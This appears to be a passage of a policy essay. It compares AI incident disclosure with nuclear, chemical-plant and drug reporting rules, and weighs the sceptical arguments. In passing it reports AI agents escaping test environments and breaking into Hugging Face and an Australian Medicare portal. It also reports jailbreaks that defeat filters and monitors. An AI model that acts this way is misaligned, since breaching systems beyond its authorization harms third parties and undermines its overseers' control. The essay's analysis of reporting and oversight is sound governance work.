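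NextEra's shareholders had almost nothing at stake. The company already planned to close Duane Arnold that October, so it chose not to repair the plant, though it has since decided to restart it around 2029. A rule based on materiality would have produced little or no disclosure of the event, yet operators of every plant that draws its cooling water from a river could learn from it. This is probably the best example of what fixed triggers add to investor disclosure.

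Adding up many such results gives an estimate for the whole industry, even if no plant has melted down. Suppose that over 1,000 reactor-years there are 100 events that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a meltdown, and two that each had a 1 in 100 chance. Together they add up to 0.01 plus 0.02, or 0.03 expected meltdowns. Dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives a risk of 3 in 100,000 per reactor each year.

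When researchers working for the NRC first did this, they screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They estimated in 1982 that American reactors had been suffering severe core damage at a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 events per 1,000 reactor-years, far above the 1975 government estimate of about 1 per 20,000 reactor-years. The industry replied that the new estimate was far too high, and its size did depend heavily on a few events, including Three Mile Island. But the researchers could not have made the estimate without a decade of routine reports.

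AI has no equivalent of the plant model, so nobody can yet turn eight successes in 20 into a conditional probability of disaster. A regulator could begin more crudely by recording how many independent safeguards remained between each event and serious harm. If an agent leaves its test environment, it is better for a second barrier to stop it than for it to stop only because it has finished its task. A few hundred reports sorted this way might show which safeguards tend to fail together.

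### The private layer

The commission that investigated Three Mile Island also wanted the industry to police itself. Within months, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to it.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for a couple of weeks. Many of the team's members are experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team watches the control room and the maintenance crews, interviews people at every level and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings or the reports behind them, but it reveals the ratings to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive with a poorly rated plant therefore has to face the people whose opinion probably matters most. INPO also studies events at individual plants and sends the lessons to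 all the others, which nobody managed to do after 1977.

The ratings also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, covers damage to their plants. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

The main argument for secrecy is that people are more candid with colleagues than with the public. A shift supervisor may admit to a visiting supervisor from another company that the crew has stopped following a procedure, but wouldn't if the admission could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Utilities also want the truth about one another out of self-interest, because they understood after Three Mile Island that a meltdown anywhere could shut down reactors everywhere. The political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from that idea.

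Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania supports both sides. For years, INPO had been telling the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that the plant was badly run, but little changed, and the people living nearby did not know about the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and within months its president had resigned and its chief executive had announced an early retirement. Peer pressure could evidently influence a company's top management, but it worked only after the regulator had acted.

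The central objection to the private layer is that outsiders can't tell whether INPO's standards are strict, whether a low rating leads to repairs or whether ratings drift upward when the industry is short of money. NRC inspectors can read the evaluations at the plants, which gives some protection, but the public has to trust the inspectors too.

### Critical Mass and the secrecy of shared reports

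In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a citizens' group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, asked the NRC under the Freedom of Information Act for reports on plant events. INPO had given the agency these reports voluntarily, on the condition that it not pass them on without permission. The act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information, and the group and the agency fought for eight years over whether the reports qualified.

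In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 7 to 4 for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It held that information a company voluntarily gives the government is confidential if the company would not customarily release it. The majority reasoned that companies would soon stop volunteering information if the agency published it. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented because judges would no longer check whether a company's practice of withholding information was reasonable.

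At the time, the ruling made voluntary reports much easier to withhold than compulsory ones. If the government had compelled a company to provide information, the agency could usually withhold it only by showing that release would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to get in future. The Supreme Court removed most of that difference in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy, whether or not the owner had to provide it. A 2016 amendment makes withholding slightly harder by requiring agencies to foresee some actual harm from release, though courts have disagreed about what kind of harm counts.

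An AI developer could therefore share bad test results with a federal agency and be fairly confident that a journalist could not obtain them. But this also means a law that requires reporting will not necessarily inform the public. If Congress wants AI reports to be as open as licensee event reports, it should require in the law that they be published.

### What utilities tell investors

Since so much is already public, a nuclear company's annual report adds little about accidents. Constellation Energy, which owns the largest fleet of American reactors, warns shareholders that a major accident could cause loss of life and property damage, that its liability could exceed its resources, including insurance, and that an accident at another company's plant could hurt it too. These warnings barely change from year to year. The accompanying figures are financial, mainly what the company might owe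 under the industry's shared insurance scheme, and none is an estimate of the chance of an accident.

Anthropic's prospectus is franker than this about what has already gone wrong, because it describes the company's models breaking into other organizations' systems. But vague risk factors do less damage in an industry where a regulator publishes the details. A Constellation shareholder can look up each unplanned shutdown on the NRC's website, usually a day after it happened, along with the agency's inspection findings and its rating of each plant. Anthropic's shareholders have no such source.

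### Copying the public layer

The most developed proposal for AI reporting is *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom were researchers at Google DeepMind. They observed that the AI Incident Database, the main public collection of AI mishaps, had more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harm from released systems, leaving out near misses and dangerous test results. They proposed that developers report both.

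Under the scheme Kolt and colleagues propose, information about how a company builds its models would go only to government. Evaluation results, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. The eight successes in 20 would fall into this second group, since the list of reportable cyber findings includes evidence that a model can discover and exploit security flaws. Kolt and colleagues admit that the line between the two groups is blurry, since a new training technique might be both a trade secret and a safety measure.

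They did not settle what should trigger a report. It could be due a fixed number of days before release, or whenever a model crosses a capability or risk threshold, though they noted that a threshold may be harder to define. The nuclear rules suggest using specific events instead. The right-hand column below is an illustration, not part of anyone's proposal.

| Nuclear trigger | Possible AI equivalent |
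|---|---|
| The plant breaches a limit in its license | A model crosses a capability threshold that a regulator has approved |
| One fault disables two independent safety systems | One jailbreak defeats both the filter on requests and the monitor that watches the model |
| The protection system shuts down a running reactor | An emergency control cuts off an agent that has left its test environment |
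| The operator plans a news release or tells another agency | The developer does the same about a safety problem |

The first row would cover the case that SB 53 misses, in which a developer gets a dangerous result, shelves the model and tells no one. The words "that a regulator has approved" are essential because the NRC approves the operating limits in a plant's license, whereas AI developers choose their own thresholds. A four-hour version of the third row would have required OpenAI to call a regulator on the day it discovered that its agent had escaped, even if it did not yet know that Hugging Face was the victim. The Australian government might have heard about the breach of its Medicare portal in June if the rule had also required a call to the owner of the affected system.

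The agency that receives the reports has to be competent. Kolt and colleagues say such agencies need secure systems, technical skill, independence and the legal power to respond, and they concede that governments will need significant time and talent to build this. The NRC has more than 2,000 employees, and industry fees pay for most of its work. California's emergency office was not set up to analyze AI models. The number of reports could also be a problem. The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, and most of them run for months without an unplanned shutdown, while AI companies run enormous numbers of agents. If every blocked action required a report, the office would receive far more than it could handle, so the triggers would have to be much rarer events.

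In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) also regard nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI, but they put less trust in compliance with lists. They cite research finding that Japan's oversight system before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while companies followed the formal procedures. They suspect that AI companies could do the same with models they use only internally. They would therefore have developers document how they looked for problems, which risks they accepted for which benefits, and why. They would add this to the voluntary risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and have a federal body certify the companies that comply.

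This criticism is fair, because triggers catch only the kinds of events that someone anticipated. But a company can fake records of good practice more easily than it can hide its failure to report a shutdown. It can write many pages about its safety culture whether or not it has one. The two proposals work better together, because triggers supply the facts and documentation shows whether the company tried to understand them.

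The US federal government has adopted neither. When Kolt and colleagues wrote their paper, an executive order from President Biden required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule on regular reports. No one has set up the certification body that Kierans and colleagues proposed. The closest equivalents are the incident-reporting rules in the EU's code of practice and in the California and New York laws.

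### Copying the private layer

Kolt and colleagues also designed an exchange of lessons like INPO's, in which a developer would receive other companies' safety reports only if it contributed its own. Reports to competitors could leave out the company's name, though governments would see it. A developer might also have to post a bond, which it would get back gradually by taking part in good faith. A law that made reporting compulsory could protect companies from being sued over what they reported. Kolt and colleagues thought this protection might be necessary, partly because a duty to disclose could discourage some companies from testing rigorously.

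Part of this now exists. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement gives a developer that finds a new kind of jailbreak a quick way to warn the others.

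But the Forum lacks most of what gave INPO its influence. It doesn't send teams of engineers from rival companies to inspect its members, and it doesn't rate members or affect their insurance premiums. No AI regulator has the power to close a company that ignores its peers, the way the NRC closed Peach Bottom. What members tell one another is confidential, so outsiders don't know whether they share their worst findings.

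The Forum also does not include every company that poses or faces the danger. All American nuclear operators belong to INPO, but xAI and the leading Chinese developers were not members of the Forum when it announced the agreement. Hugging Face was not a member either, so even if OpenAI had warned every other member that its agents were getting out of their test environments, the warning would not have gone to Hugging Face, which the agents were about to break into.

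## The case for telling the people exposed, as chemical plants must

Hugging Face had more to lose from OpenAI's escaped agents than OpenAI's investors did, yet most of the rules described so far would not have required OpenAI to tell it about them. Chemical regulation in the United States gives the people whom a nearby plant could hurt a right to information about it, whether or not shareholders would care about that information.

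Investors choose their risks, expect a return for bearing them, and can sell, whereas a family living half a mile from a chlorine tank gets no return and may have moved in before the tank was there. If a company could warn only one of them, most people would want it to warn the family.

Neighbors can also act on a warning in ways that nobody else can. A fire crew that knows a tank holds chlorine will bring breathing equipment. A school can practice closing its windows and turning off the ventilation. Large evacuations also go better when someone has planned them beforehand. Over Memorial Day weekend in 2026, 50,000 residents and more than 20 schools had to evacuate because a chemical tank near Los Angeles might explode, according to LA School Report's *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk*.

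The people exposed also have the strongest reason to demand safeguards. In the earlier example, shareholders would vote down a safeguard that saved the public twice what it cost. The public would want it but couldn't ask for it without knowing about the danger.

### From Bhopal to the right to know

On the night of the Bhopal leak in 1984, doctors in the city did not know which gas their patients had breathed. In August 1985 a sister plant in West Virginia leaked a different toxic chemical and sent more than 100 people to hospital.

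Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. It requires plants to give local officials a yearly inventory of their hazardous chemicals and to report large spills immediately. It also created local emergency planning committees, whose members include firefighters, health officials, journalists, residents and plant owners. Each committee writes an emergency plan, reviews it every year and answers residents' questions about chemicals nearby. A separate part of the act created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of how much of each listed chemical a plant releases in a year.

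In perhaps a third of places, the information required by law goes to a committee that may never meet. A 2023 survey cited in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, a 2026 proposal by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), counted 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or whose status was unknown.

An inventory also doesn't show how far a gas cloud could travel. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make plants estimate that distance, and the EPA issued the detailed rule in 1996. Plants holding more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or flammable chemical had to file their first risk management plans by June 1999. The rule now covers about 11,500 facilities, including refineries, water treatment works and refrigerated warehouses.

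### What goes into a risk management plan

Every plan contains a worst-case scenario, and the EPA prescribes most of the assumptions. For a toxic gas, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (2011) requires the plant to assume that the largest amount it keeps in any one vessel or pipe all escapes at ground level in ten minutes. The plant must also assume a wind of 1.5 meters per second and the stable air of a calm night, which keep the gas concentrated, and the highest temperature of the past three years. These conditions may never occur together, since the hottest moment of a year seldom comes at night.

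The plant may count safeguards that work without people, machinery or power, such as a wall around a tank, if they would survive the accident. It may also count a rule that limits how full the tank can be. Other safeguards, such as alarms, sprinklers and automatic shut-off valves, don't count.

The plant then calculates how far the gas would travel before thinning to the concentration the EPA sets for that chemical. It draws a circle with that radius, estimates how many people live inside and notes any schools, hospitals and prisons. For a flammable gas, the plant assumes the whole quantity explodes.

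All but the lowest-risk plants must also describe an alternative scenario, which has to be more likely than the worst case but should normally still reach beyond the plant's fence. For this scenario, the plant assumes typical weather and can take shut-off valves into account. It also has more freedom in choosing the scenario, so it can pick a mild one. Contra Costa County, a center of oil refining in California, therefore asked for the "worst credible release scenario" in Contra Costa Health's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1998).

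The last item is a five-year accident history. It excludes near misses and covers releases that killed or injured people, caused significant damage at the plant, or forced neighbors to evacuate or stay indoors. For each one, the plant gives the quantity released, the weather, the cause if known, and what it changed afterwards.

A blank accident history is weak evidence of safety. In 2023, the EPA counted 81 accidents among 11,510 facilities. At that rate, if accidents were spread evenly, about 96 percent of facilities would have no accidents to report after five years.

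### One chlorine rail car

A case study from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers describes a site in Missouri where workers unload chlorine from rail cars to make bleach. Nearly 1,500 people live or work within a mile. The towns of Festus and Crystal City, which have 14,000 residents in total, are three miles away. The hoses stay connected to the car overnight, and a connected car counts as part of the plant under the federal rule.

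A standard chlorine rail car holds 90 tons, and in the worst case all of it would escape over ten minutes. The EPA's calculator puts the danger distance at more than 25 miles, according to figures collected by Chemical Facility Security News (2015). A circle with a 25-mile radius covers about 1,960 square miles. If an average of 300 people live in each square mile, the plan would list about 590,000 residents within the circle.

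For the alternative scenario, suppose an unloading hose splits, the automatic valves close, and the gas is dangerous up to half a mile away. If the 1,500 people are spread evenly, about a quarter of them are inside this smaller circle.

| | Worst case | Alternative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | The whole car empties in ten minutes | An unloading hose splits |
| Weather | Nearly still, stable air | Typical for the site |
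| Shut-off valves | Ignored | Counted |
| Distance | More than 25 miles | 0.5 miles (assumed) |
| People in the circle | 590,000 (assumed density) | About 380 |
| Probability | None required | None required |

Neither population figure is a forecast of casualties. Wind carries a cloud in one direction, so most people in the circle would smell nothing. The limit for chlorine, about 3 parts per million, is also well below what usually kills, and is roughly the level at which an hour's exposure begins to cause serious harm. In 2005 a damaged rail car in Graniteville, South Carolina, released about 60 tons of chlorine. Nine people died, most of them at a textile mill beside the track, and officials evacuated about 5,400 people living within a mile.

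Engineers have long complained that the prescribed accident is unrealistic. Quest Consultants' *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program* points out that in a credible worst case, the vessel's largest pipe usually breaks off, and the leak rate depends on the pressure, the temperature and the size of the hole, none of which the ten-minute rule takes into account.

But if companies could choose their own assumptions, the results would be hard to compare. Chlorine industry guidance once put the danger distance for a 90-ton rail car at about 42 miles, and a later edition put it at a third of a mile for the same concentration of gas. The newer figure may well be more accurate. But if two plants differed only in which edition they used, a neighbor could easily conclude, wrongly, that the one using the older edition was far more dangerous. The federal rule is also open to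 this problem, because it specifies the accident but lets plants choose among recognized models of how gas spreads.

Companies report the worst case without a probability, so they can't dismiss a frightening scenario by estimating its chance at one in a million, and the fire department has something to plan for. The main drawback is that two plants with identical tanks report the same distance even if one replaces its valves every year and the other lets them rust. A plant can reduce its distance only by keeping less of the chemical or containing it better. If the Missouri site used one-ton cylinders instead of a rail car, its distance would fall to three miles, but its workers would have to connect and disconnect containers far more often, which might make small leaks more likely.

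### Substantial risk, eight hours and Seveso

A risk management plan describes a hazard the company already knows about. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 contains the duty that most closely resembles reporting a bad test result. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The company doesn't need proof, and an unexpected cluster of tumors in laboratory rats can be enough. The EPA has interpreted "immediately" as 30 days, or 24 hours for an emergency such as a serious spill. It publishes the reports after removing trade secrets.

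Companies have often failed to comply. When the EPA offered reduced penalties for overdue reports in 1991, companies sent in more than 10,000, but DuPont continued to withhold findings about a chemical used to make Teflon. Letting the company decide what counts as substantial is a weakness this rule shares with materiality, although the test here is whether the finding matters to people's health.

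A similar duty for AI would probably give the developer 30 days to disclose the eight successes in 20 attempts, and the deadline would apply whether or not it released the model. A developer that had shelved the model could still argue that software poses no risk if nobody runs it.

The deadline for reporting accidents is shorter. A plant must notify the Chemical Safety Board, a small federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, within eight hours of a release that kills or seriously injures someone or causes at least $1 million in property damage. Congress called for such a rule in 1990, but the board didn't issue one until 2020, after a court ordered it to. The property damage threshold is far lower than SB 53's billion dollars. But the report goes to investigators in Washington, so neighbors still depend on the plant and local officials for a warning.

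The European Union's rules are named after Seveso, an Italian town where a 1976 accident at a chemical plant released dioxin. Officials began evacuating residents more than two weeks later. The current version, the Seveso III directive of 2012, requires that people who could be affected by an accident at one of the most hazardous sites receive safety instructions at least every five years without having to ask. The operator's safety report must describe possible major accidents and either their probability or the conditions in which they would occur. A European resident can therefore learn more than an American one about how likely an accident is, but has to trust the company's estimate.

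### The fight over the 2024 rule

American residents mostly have to ask for safety information, and what they may ask for has changed with each president. The EPA gave everyone the right to request it from a plant in 2017, withdrew that right in 2019 and restored a narrower version in March 2024. Under the 2024 rule, anyone who lives, works or spends significant time within six miles of a plant can ask for its accident history, emergency arrangements and other details, and the plant has 45 days to answer. The EPA chose six miles because about 90 percent of worst-case distances for toxic chemicals are no longer than that. Under a 1999 law, the public can still see the worst-case results mainly in federal reading rooms.

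Beyond disclosure, the 2024 rule required outside audits after an accident and made refineries and chemical manufacturers study safer technologies. Some states and industry groups challenged the rule in court, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. Most of the rule's new provisions, including the right to ask for information, would not apply until May 2027.

In February 2026, the EPA proposed to undo much of this. Plants would no longer have to answer requests, and residents would instead search an EPA website by county or plant name. The EPA would remove the site's map and would not promise information in languages other than English. It estimates that the whole package would save industry about $235 million to $240 million a year, but only $12.7 million of that, or about $1,100 per plant, would come from changing the disclosure rules.

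A website lets residents look up the information without approaching the plant or waiting 45 days, and it works even where the local committee has stopped meeting. But someone who doesn't know a plant's name has to search a whole county's list of plants to find out which one is upwind.

Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists testified against the rollback at the EPA's hearing in March. In *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, Minovi (2026) compared six years of campaigning over the rule to a "never-ending game of ping pong". The rollback was still a proposal in late September, when the environmental law group Earthjustice urged the EPA to drop it in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. Earthjustice counts more than 2,800 incidents at covered plants since 2004, in which 113 people died and about 764,000 were told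 to evacuate or stay indoors.

### Does telling the neighbors make plants safer?

The EPA justifies the rollback partly by a fall in accidents, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Allowing for the smaller number of plants, the rate fell by about 41 percent. The 2024 rule can't have caused this decline, which happened before it. The decline also doesn't show that earlier disclosure worked, because equipment and management changed too and there is no comparison group. But releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50 percent in recent years, according to SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026). The two counts may well cover different events and years.

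The evidence on routine pollution is better. The economist James Hamilton found that publicly traded companies in the EPA's first Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it was published in June 1989, so investors evidently learned something from it. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals tracked throughout that period fell by almost half. Some of that drop may reflect new pollution laws or changes in how companies estimated their releases, which the EPA did not measure itself.

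Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found a clearer test in drinking water. From 1998, federal law required suppliers to report contamination to their customers every year, but only larger suppliers had to mail the report to every household. Bennear and Olmstead compared 517 Massachusetts suppliers between 1990 and 2003. Those required to mail the reports cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent, and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Sending people the information without waiting for them to ask apparently mattered, which supports the Seveso approach.

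Evidence from mining suggests that disclosing safety records to investors can also protect workers. Since 2010, listed mine owners have had to include their safety records in their financial reports, even though the records were already public. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these owners' mines with those of unlisted owners and found that safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent.

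All of these studies measure events that happen often enough to count. Nobody has shown that publishing worst-case scenarios prevents catastrophic accidents, which are so rare that this would be very hard to show. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reported in 2006 that 284 facilities had switched to less dangerous chemicals or processes, or moved to safer locations. The report relied on facilities that answered a survey, and many of them gave security or cost as a reason for the change.

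Disclosure may still help people survive an accident it fails to prevent. A 2025 review cited by the EPA concluded that education before an emergency improves people's knowledge and intention to act. Intentions are easier to measure than behavior, though, and people who intend to stay indoors may run when they smell gas.

### A worst-case statement for AI models

An AI version could require every developer to publish a worst-case statement for each new model, using the same assumptions. For example, though this is not an existing proposal, testers could assume that criminals had stolen the model and removed its filters, then try a standard set of tasks with a fixed budget and the best available tools.

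Filters and account monitoring would not count, for the same reason that shut-off valves don't. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data might be the closest equivalent to a wall around a tank, because it works without anyone watching. It would count only if the model still lacked the knowledge after a determined attempt to train it on the missing material.

In the payroll example, the worst-case statement might report the 14 successes in 20 attempts that a better-equipped team could get, rather than the eight that the developer got. An alternative scenario, with the filters on and an ordinary criminal as the user, might give one success in 20. The third part would be an incident history, which for OpenAI would include the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. Customers could then compare developers, which is difficult now because each one designs its own tests.

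OpenAI has already done something close to the first part. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained a copy of one of the company's models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before the company released the original for public download. The copy was still less capable than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's "High" threshold.

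The statement could quickly lose its value as models improve. The EPA's calculator stops at 25 miles, so the plan for one rail car of chlorine looks much like the plan for a worse hazard. Similarly, if every leading model could help a skilled group cause mass casualties, every statement would show the same maximum result. The tasks would have to get harder to show differences between models.

A bigger difficulty is that the people exposed to AI risks do not all live in one area, as a chemical plant's neighbors do. For the payroll test, they are the staff and customers of every company with similar defenses, and for a biological weapon they are everyone, so no local committee could represent them. The statement would have to go to bodies that can act for them, such as public health agencies and the groups through which banks and hospitals already exchange warnings about cyberattacks. If a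 hospital network learns that models can now get past defenses like its own, it can strengthen them, but an ordinary resident can do little to prepare for an engineered virus except press for stricter laws.

Even that depends on where people live. Within 90 days of a serious accident, an American chemical plant must hold a public meeting where neighbors can question its managers. Australians who use Medicare would have to travel to San Francisco to question OpenAI's managers at a similar meeting, and they can't vote for the legislators who regulate the company there.

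## The case that these industries are poor models for AI

Some people think that none of these industries is a good guide to AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes an "analogy trap", in which lawmakers treat AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure and end up with rules that overlap and contradict one another. But when a senator remarked at a hearing in May 2023 that nobody may build a nuclear reactor without a license and proposed the same rule for AI, Sam Altman called it "a great analogy", according to a policy brief from the Peace Research Center Prague.

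### Where the danger lies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed the sceptical case furthest. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their first example is phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords. The email itself is often ordinary, and the malicious part is an attachment or web page that the model never processes, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Similarly, most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary biology.

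In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note that conventional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas frontier AI developers look for abilities that could matter anywhere.

On this view, the eight successes in the payroll example reflect both the model and the network. If every company fixed the weaknesses that the model exploited, the same model might score zero.

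Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense for the model itself and others for its use. Chemical regulation already deals with risks that depend on their surroundings. A chlorine tank in an empty desert threatens almost nobody, so the EPA specifies the weather a plant must assume when it analyzes a possible leak, and requires it to count the people nearby. AI testers could similarly specify the network used in a test. Under nuclear law, according to Kierans and colleagues, an operator remains liable for damage that intruders do if its own security was inadequate.

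Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should keep testing models, to give early warning of what attackers can now do so that other people can strengthen their defenses. Tests can serve that purpose only if developers disclose the results. Their main objection is to using tests to judge whether a model is safe.

### Bombs and power stations

Many critics of the nuclear analogy are thinking of weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls AI policy built on the comparison "conceptually flawed", because AI is a general-purpose technology. The proposals it criticizes include an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to bombs. Kierans and colleagues answer that they are comparing AI with civilian nuclear power stations, where the danger is an accident.

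*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a legislature that wants to copy a reporting rule also needs to know whether the conditions that made the rule work exist for AI.

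### Place and purpose

A reactor stays in one place and a drug is labeled for particular diseases, but an AI model has no fixed location or use. Klyman and Piliero (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) argue that the sharp separation between civil and military nuclear programs makes them much easier to control, and that AI has no such separation. Copying also makes AI harder to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, and the developer cannot recall every copy.

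The nuclear line may not have been so sharp. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear technology were disputes about where the line lay. Governments had to negotiate it, and lawmakers can do the same for AI, as California did when it set the threshold for catastrophe at 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

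The copying problem applies fully only to models that people can download. Most customers of the leading American developers use models that run on computers the developer controls or rents, so the developer can withdraw a model faster than a drug company could retrieve medicine from people's homes. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and announced the same day that it was disabling two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers.

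### An ability that customers pay for

The ability that makes an AI model dangerous can also be the reason customers buy it. Companies pay for models that find flaws in software, and criminals want the same ability. In the drug and nuclear industries, by contrast, customers don't want the harmful effects, such as liver damage or a meltdown.

The June order illustrates the problem. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak that was essentially a request for Fable 5 to read code and fix the flaws in it. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but defenders do make such requests every day.

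Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) adds that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone can download these tools, and they have become an important part of cyber defense. A notice that a model has crossed a hacking threshold therefore doesn't show whether attackers or defenders will gain more from the model.

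The older industries have faced this difficulty too. Chlorine disinfects water because it is highly reactive, which is also why it burns lungs. Opioids relieve pain and slow breathing through the same receptors. Regulators can make opioid manufacturers report deaths and can limit who buys the drugs without first deciding whether opioids are good or bad overall. An AI developer could likewise report what a model can do, which customers can use those capabilities, and what checks those customers have passed.

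### No license to lose

The NRC and the FDA get much of their information because companies need their permission. A utility that refuses to answer the NRC's questions can lose its license, and a drug developer that refuses to answer the FDA's cannot test its drug on people. American AI developers generally need no such permission. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release their most capable models (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The testing program does not let agencies require a license or other approval before a model is released, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*.

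Ten days later, the government used its power over exports to force two models off the market anyway. Its directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models, and the company said it could comply only by blocking all users. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review of its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

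The government can therefore stop a model without a licensing law. But export controls lead to much less disclosure than an FDA clinical hold. The FDA must give the company written reasons, which the company can share with investors. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The public learned of the order immediately but had to rely on Anthropic's guess about the reason. Anthropic said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

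Kapoor and Narayanan are warier of such powers. In their view, a government that tried to keep dangerous abilities scarce would first have to require licenses, then limit downloadable models, and perhaps control what researchers may publish. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. They would rather build resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience "the most neglected component" of the defenses against AI risks.

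This is a serious argument against licensing, but a much weaker one against disclosure. A chemical plant files its worst-case scenario without waiting for the EPA to approve it, and a company must report a substantial risk under the Toxic Substances Control Act whether or not it holds a permit. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list transparency and auditing among the measures both sides of the debate support.

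Some sceptics think rules for products come too late. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complains that many proposals don't address the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. For example, a rule that applied only at the point of sale would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had not yet released the models.

### The speed of change

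A reactor can run for sixty years, and most drugs spend about a decade in development. AI developers replace their best models within months. If a developer had a year to post its test results, as drug companies usually do, many readers would learn about a model that nobody used any more.

Regulators are also slow, as the Chemical Safety Board's thirty-year delay over accident reports shows. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the system for controlling nuclear weapons did not need rebuilding every few years, but each new digital technology could require new controls.

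Lawmakers can partly avoid this problem by tying disclosure rules to events instead of test scores. A threshold such as five successes on the payroll test becomes useless once every model succeeds 20 times. A trigger such as "an agent reached a computer that its developer had not authorized it to use" is likely to stay meaningful for much longer. The nuclear industry's four-hour reporting deadline would work equally well for a machine that its owner expected to replace in six months.

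AI companies could collect a useful number of near misses much faster than the nuclear industry did, because they run far more agents than there are reactors. The NRC's researchers needed a decade of reports from the whole industry to make their first estimate of meltdown risk based on small events. But the AI records would also go out of date sooner, because companies replace models quickly and a safeguard that stopped one model might not stop its successor.

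### Findings that apply to rivals

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If one developer finds that its model can break into company networks, its rivals' models will probably soon be able to as well, whether or not the rivals test for it. Keeping the first model off the market would then delay the danger by only a few months. The honest developer would lose sales, and its competitors could release equally dangerous models without disclosing the risk. In June, Anthropic made a related complaint that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what had alarmed the government.

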